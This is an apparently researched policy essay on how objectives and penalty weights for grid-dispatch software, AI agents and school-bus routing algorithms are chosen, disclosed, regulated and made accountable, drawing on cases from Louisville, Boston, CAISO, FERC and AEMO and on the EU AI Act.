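Several days before the launch, an internal report warned district leaders to expect buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late at more than 70 schools. When one school pointed out that its buses were due more than an hour after classes ended, the central office in effect told it to wait and see what happened on the first day. Prismatic Services' *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2024), a summary for state legislators, criticises the district for not adjusting its schedule to allow for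 testing or feedback. A staged plan would have made someone responsible for deciding whether the delays forecast in the internal report were a reason to stop.

On the day, 68% of recorded bus arrivals came after the opening bell. The share rose from 45% at schools that started at 7:40 to 82% at those that started at 9:40, which suggests that delays on early runs carried over to later ones. Some of the late arrivals may be false alarms, because the district had not set up its tracking software properly. A pilot at a few early schools would have missed most of the delay, so a useful pilot needed buses that made all their runs.

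The district cancelled six days of classes (Blad, 2023, *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*). Its management later accepted 16 of the audit's 17 recommendations but disputed parts of the audit's account, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). Like Louisville, Howard County, Maryland, skipped rehearsals that year. Its bus contractor, Zum, "did not dry run all its routes", according to a statement in CBS News' *Missteps of 2023 Howard County school bus issues revealed in audit report*. Zum strongly disagreed with the Howard County audit.

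Louisville's second attempt was closer to a staged launch. Newsday's *Kentucky school district to restart school year after busing fiasco cancels classes* reported that elementary and middle schools reopened first, on a Friday, and that the last child got off the bus by 7:43 pm. Staging alone can't explain the improvement, because fewer children were travelling and staff had had a week to repair the routes, but it did mean that a failure that Friday would have stranded fewer children.

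## Who sets the objective and who answers for it

Tests can show the value an agent's decisions imply for spare capacity, or for avoiding an hour without power in South, but not what those values should be, so somebody has to choose them.

### Why the weights are public choices

Some numbers in the island's specification are matters of fact. If an engineer misjudges how often plant A fails or how long plant C takes to start, the plants' records will eventually show the mistake. But no record could show that the owners were wrong to accept a higher risk of blackouts in return for lower bills, because that depends on how much people mind blackouts compared with higher bills.

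The choice also shifts costs between groups. If customers share the extra $500 an hour for running C in proportion to their demand, North pays $300 and South $200. If the operator allocates any shortage to minimise total cost, South bears the whole 40 MW cut when A fails. North then pays $300 an hour for protection that only South receives. If C stays off, North saves the $300 and South bears all the risk. An engineer who picks either setting is deciding how to divide cost and risk between the two districts, perhaps without realising it.

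This argument is strongest for networks that people can't leave, such as South's grid, because residents have no other. A retailer can reasonably set its own weights for crisps, because a shopper who finds none can try the shop next door.

A common reply is that expert bodies choose better than voters or politicians. Penalty prices interact in ways that few people outside the field understand. In California, for example, a price cap erased the ranking between the state's own customers and exports. Politicians may also be tempted to cut spare capacity before an election, because voters see the lower bills at once but see the benefit of the reserve only when a plant fails.

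These are good reasons for experts to calculate the numbers, but experts have interests too. The public blames grid operators far more readily for a blackout than for an expensive reserve, which may help to explain why Texas bought so much reserve. ERCOT itself said that the size of its reserve was a question for the state's regulator. It would be sensible for a body that answers to the public to choose the acceptable risk and the sharing rule, and for engineers to turn those choices into penalty prices.

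Prices are some evidence of what people want. A factory that accepts a discount for an interruptible supply gives some indication of what an outage would cost it. But everyone on a circuit gets the same reliability, so a household can't buy more without buying its own battery, and what it would pay depends on its income.

In a shortage, officials may also have chosen the market price. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most American wholesale electricity markets, recorded a dispute over such a price in its *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2009). California's grid operator, CAISO, proposed basing prices on the bid cap, then $500 per MWh, when its software relaxed a transmission line's limit. WPTF, a group of power traders, argued that this would suppress prices and asked for $1,500, the figure CAISO had originally proposed. Anyone who later used those prices to measure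 what customers wanted would partly have been measuring CAISO's choice.

### Penalty prices in published rules

The same order approved a separate penalty price of $5,000 per MWh, the most the software would spend to relieve one megawatt-hour of congestion before relaxing a line's limit. If that relief took 10 MWh from a badly placed plant at $490 each, the total would be $4,900 and the software would buy the power. If it took 11 MWh, the total would be $5,390 and the software would relax the limit instead. CAISO meant the figure to approximate the point at which a prudent operator would stop buying. Cutting the schedules of customers with older contracts for use of the lines carried a higher penalty price, so the software would relax a line's limit first. FERC called the proposal a "reasonable balancing" of competing interests, which suggests that setting these prices was a policy decision.

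CAISO later proposed lowering the $5,000 figure to $1,500 in the real-time market because of extremely high congestion costs, according to FERC (2013). The software would then relax limits on the same wires at less than a third of the previous cost.

After the 2020 outages, CAISO revised the sequence in which it cuts local customers, exports and power passing through California. FERC ruled that the penalty prices that determine this sequence had to be in the tariff, the set of market rules that FERC approves, because they significantly affect the service customers get. CAISO also asked for authority to change these prices for up to 90 days at a time if it notified the market and explained why. FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2022) rejected this request because it went beyond what FERC had told CAISO to file, but left CAISO free to apply again.

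Order No. 844, which FERC issued in 2018, requires every market operator under FERC to state in its tariff its penalty prices for line limits, the circumstances in which those penalties can set market prices, and any procedure for changing them temporarily. The operators must also report each month when and why their staff ordered plants to run (FERC 2020). The public can therefore see some of the human overrides as well as the software's settings.

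Australia publishes a longer list. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) covers every type of constraint in the main market's dispatch software and calculates the cost of a violation as follows:

cost = penalty factor × market price cap × MW of violation

With a price cap of $10,000 (an invented figure), a factor of 360 makes each megawatt of violation cost $3.6 million. The factors are this high to preserve a ranking, and they do not estimate harm. The network's basic safety limits have a factor of 360 and rank above the balance of supply and demand, so the software will plan to cut off customers before it breaks those limits, a choice that anyone can read and dispute.

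However, one of AEMO's own managers approved the 2024 schedule, so publication does not guarantee public approval. WattClarity's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025) reports that new factors took effect in September 2025.

In Western Australia, where AEMO runs a separate market, the rules let it make urgent changes if it publishes them with reasons. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists three rounds of penalty changes between 30 October and 4 December 2025. The first raised several penalties because the software had been breaking safety limits. The last returned four of them to their earlier values and adjusted others, because the software was switching off plants that should have stayed on. If a regulator had insisted on approving each change in advance, these faults might have remained for months.

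AEMO must also count how often the software breaks its constraints. AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) lists 9,127 cases for April to June 2025. About 97% of them involved limits on how quickly plants can raise their output. The software broke no constraint in 70% of dispatch intervals.

### The equivalent for a learned policy or a prompt

The owner of a learned policy could publish the weights in its training reward, but these weights do not determine what the policy does, because training may have gone badly or used a simulator with the wrong failure rate. A written prompt is even less informative about behaviour. In the beer game, a small change of wording raised one model's costs by 70%, so a regulator who approved only the prompt would not know how the agent would behave.

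The useful disclosures would therefore include behaviour as well as text.

| Published for market software | Learned policy | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty prices | Reward weights, and the prices its decisions imply in tests | Full prompt, and the prices its decisions imply over repeated runs |
| Order in which constraints give way | Which constraint it breaks first in staged conflicts | The same, with how often the answer varies |
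| Procedure for changes | Notice and new tests after retraining | Notice and new tests after any change of wording or model |
| Count of broken constraints | Log from live operation | Log from live operation |

For the island, a regulator might approve a short list of cases instead of a formula. One case could require the agent to start C whenever the chance that A fails in the next hour is above one in 2,400, the break-even point at $10,000 per MWh.

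Disclosure creates two risks. A generator that knows the penalty price can bid just below it during a shortage, and an attacker could use a list of staged conflicts to find an agent's weak points. American and Australian operators already accept the first risk. To reduce the second, operators could show the full test set only to a regulator and publish just the implied prices and the ranking.

### Boston's school start times

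Boston shows what can happen when officials make the trade-offs explicit. In 2017 its school district held a competition to improve its bus system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won (*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, The Regulatory Review, 2019). The team members were Arthur Delarue, Sébastien Martin and Dimitris Bertsimas. Bertsimas had earlier helped to define the price of fairness. *From School Buses to Start Times* reports that the team's routing software took 50 buses off the road that autumn and saved almost $5 million without lengthening the average pupil's walk or ride.

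The district then used the team's software to choose when schools should start. A bus can serve several schools only if their start times are far enough apart, so cheaper routes and convenient hours conflict. The software could combine transport costs with any number of other goals. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* explains that the criteria came from community feedback. MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* lists the aims as healthier sleep for high-school pupils, getting younger children home before dark, support for children with special needs, lower costs and greater equity.

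The equity aim responded to a disparity in school start times. Most parents preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but 30% of Black pupils started before 8:00, compared with 10% of white pupils, according to Route Fifty (2019). In December 2017 the city's School Committee approved the first new start times in 30 years, which would have affected 85% of schools.

The plan drew immediate opposition. Start times would have moved by two hours or more at seventeen elementary schools, and some children would have started up to two and a half hours earlier. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that about 200 opponents attended a committee meeting and that an online petition gained nearly 9,000 signatures. The Boston Education Justice Alliance objected that children as young as four could start at 7:15 and that the process lacked transparency, in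 the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*. One parent told the committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," according to a press round-up by the parents' group QUEST.

Opponents also disputed the plan's fairness. The district's analysis had found no link between the changes and pupils' race or family income, yet one critic quoted by QUEST called the decision racially inequitable. Both could have a point, because a two-hour change may affect rich and poor families equally often and still do more harm to a parent who works fixed shifts and can't afford childcare.

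The city dropped the plan. According to K-12 Dive, district leaders decided it was too disruptive and that parents needed more "community engagement" to understand the trade-offs. The American Civil Liberties Union had supported the protesting parents, and so had the MIT Media Lab essay's author, who later had second thoughts. The essay argues that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole.

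That may be too optimistic. A family whose child would have to start school two hours earlier can understand the city-wide benefit and still object to the change. If the objective included a term for disruption to individual schools, it was too weak to prevent changes of this size. The timing didn't help either. The software could compare many schedules, but an interactive article that let Boston Globe readers explore the trade-offs appeared only in September 2018, nine months after the vote.

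The old timetable also had winners and losers, but it had no formula that people could protest against. Explicit weights made the new plan easier to attack, and the children who already started before 8:00 kept their early starts. It is better to let people argue over several schedules before choosing one, and to limit how much any school can lose in a single year, than to hide the weights to avoid a fight.

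### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory notes describe these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A runtime shield on the island would probably qualify. The dispatch agent is harder to classify. The island can't run without dispatch, which suggests the agent isn't a safety component, but the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. Software that orders stock for shops falls outside this category.

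Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, reverse their outputs and stop them in a safe state. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties cover most of the conditions for an effective override.

The Act requires the maker to record in its technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter. But regulators do not approve these weights, and the public has no right to see them. The Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights. Such an assessment might reveal that blackouts fall mainly on one district, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure from this requirement.

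None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment had entered into force.

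The most detailed guidance for control rooms is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep a person involved in critical decisions, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and log an AI system's actions under its own identity. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

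On objectives, CISA and its partners ask only that operators check whether an AI system meets "the organization's objectives". Their example suggests that this may be too little. An imaginary company wants AI to predict faults in a generator, and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The listed stakeholders are the operations team, the repair staff and the equipment's owners, but not the people who use the power. The only item under "risk" is replacing equipment too early, though those users would probably worry more about a fault that the AI missed.

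The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory standards require operators to keep the grid within its limits and to staff control rooms with certified people who have the authority to act. These requirements are hard constraints on any objective, whether a person or a program draws up the schedule. The standards leave most decisions about cost and who bears a shortage to others.

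On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission will compare the policies with widely accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its order defines an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but the required disclosures Utility Dive describes cover uses and procedures. The commission could also ask for each system's objective and who approved it, which would add only a line to each entry in the inventory.

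FERC's rules on penalty prices therefore govern more of the objective than anything written specifically for AI, though they cover only part of it.

### Arguments over new duties

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, an agenda from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle to contain. They expect AI to displace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They want governments and companies to add protections now, before changes become too expensive.

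The comparison is a good reason to act early on fallbacks and staffing, because a utility that has lost the people who can run its grid by hand can't replace them quickly. It is a weaker reason to write particular weights into law, because weights are among the easiest things to correct later if somebody is checking them. AEMO changed its penalties three times in about five weeks.

Pendleton and colleagues acknowledge opposition in the United States, describing "antiregulation reflexes" and a widespread wish to secure the country's lead in technology. There are also practical objections. CISA and its partners warn that current technical standards for AI fit office computing better than control systems, so a duty to certify now could make operators pass tests that don't suit their systems. Uniform duties could also burden a tool that only suggests maintenance dates as heavily as one that switches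 lines. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of oversight and matches them to sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences.

Another objection is that legal duties that cover only AI would miss much of the problem. No AI agent set the penalty prices in California or Spain's rules on voltage control, and an operator could avoid an AI law by keeping an older optimiser with the same bad objective. A duty to disclose objectives could instead apply to any software that runs an essential network.

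Security is attracting more attention than objectives. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They include stronger basic cybersecurity and AI-assisted defences. These would help keep attackers from changing the island's objective but would not help its owners choose a good one.

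### When an agent's order causes a loss

Suppose a manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for an AI purchasing agent. The agent reads the same demand data twice and orders $1 million of parts that nobody needs. The supplier can usually hold the manufacturer to the order, because US law on electronic transactions allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The manufacturer resells the parts for $400,000 and loses $600,000.

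The manufacturer may recover very little of this loss from the agent's vendor. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's note for manufacturers, explains that standard contracts cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription. That would be $60,000 here, or a tenth of the loss. Many contracts also exclude consequential losses such as halted production and express freight, which are among the losses an ordering agent is most likely to cause. The manufacturer would also have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the data, the settings or its own supervision, which could involve several companies.

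Insurance might fill the gap, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that insurers have been retreating from AI risks. Allen thinks good insurance would speed up AI adoption, and so proposes government measures to build up the market.

Members of the public are in a weaker position than the manufacturer. South's residents have no contract with the vendor of the island's agent, and many American utilities exclude liability for outages in their terms of service unless the utility was grossly negligent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property and does not cover a company's surplus stock. Regulators can penalise the operator without deciding whose software failed, as India's regulator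 did when it fined IndiGo.

Foley & Lardner advise manufacturers to negotiate higher caps, require a person to approve orders above a set limit, and keep logs that show why the agent acted. A log is more useful if there is also a record of what the owners asked for. If the island's owners specified a value of lost load of $10,000 per MWh and the agent behaved as though it were $6,250, they have evidence against the vendor. They will struggle to show that the agent used the wrong value if they never chose one.
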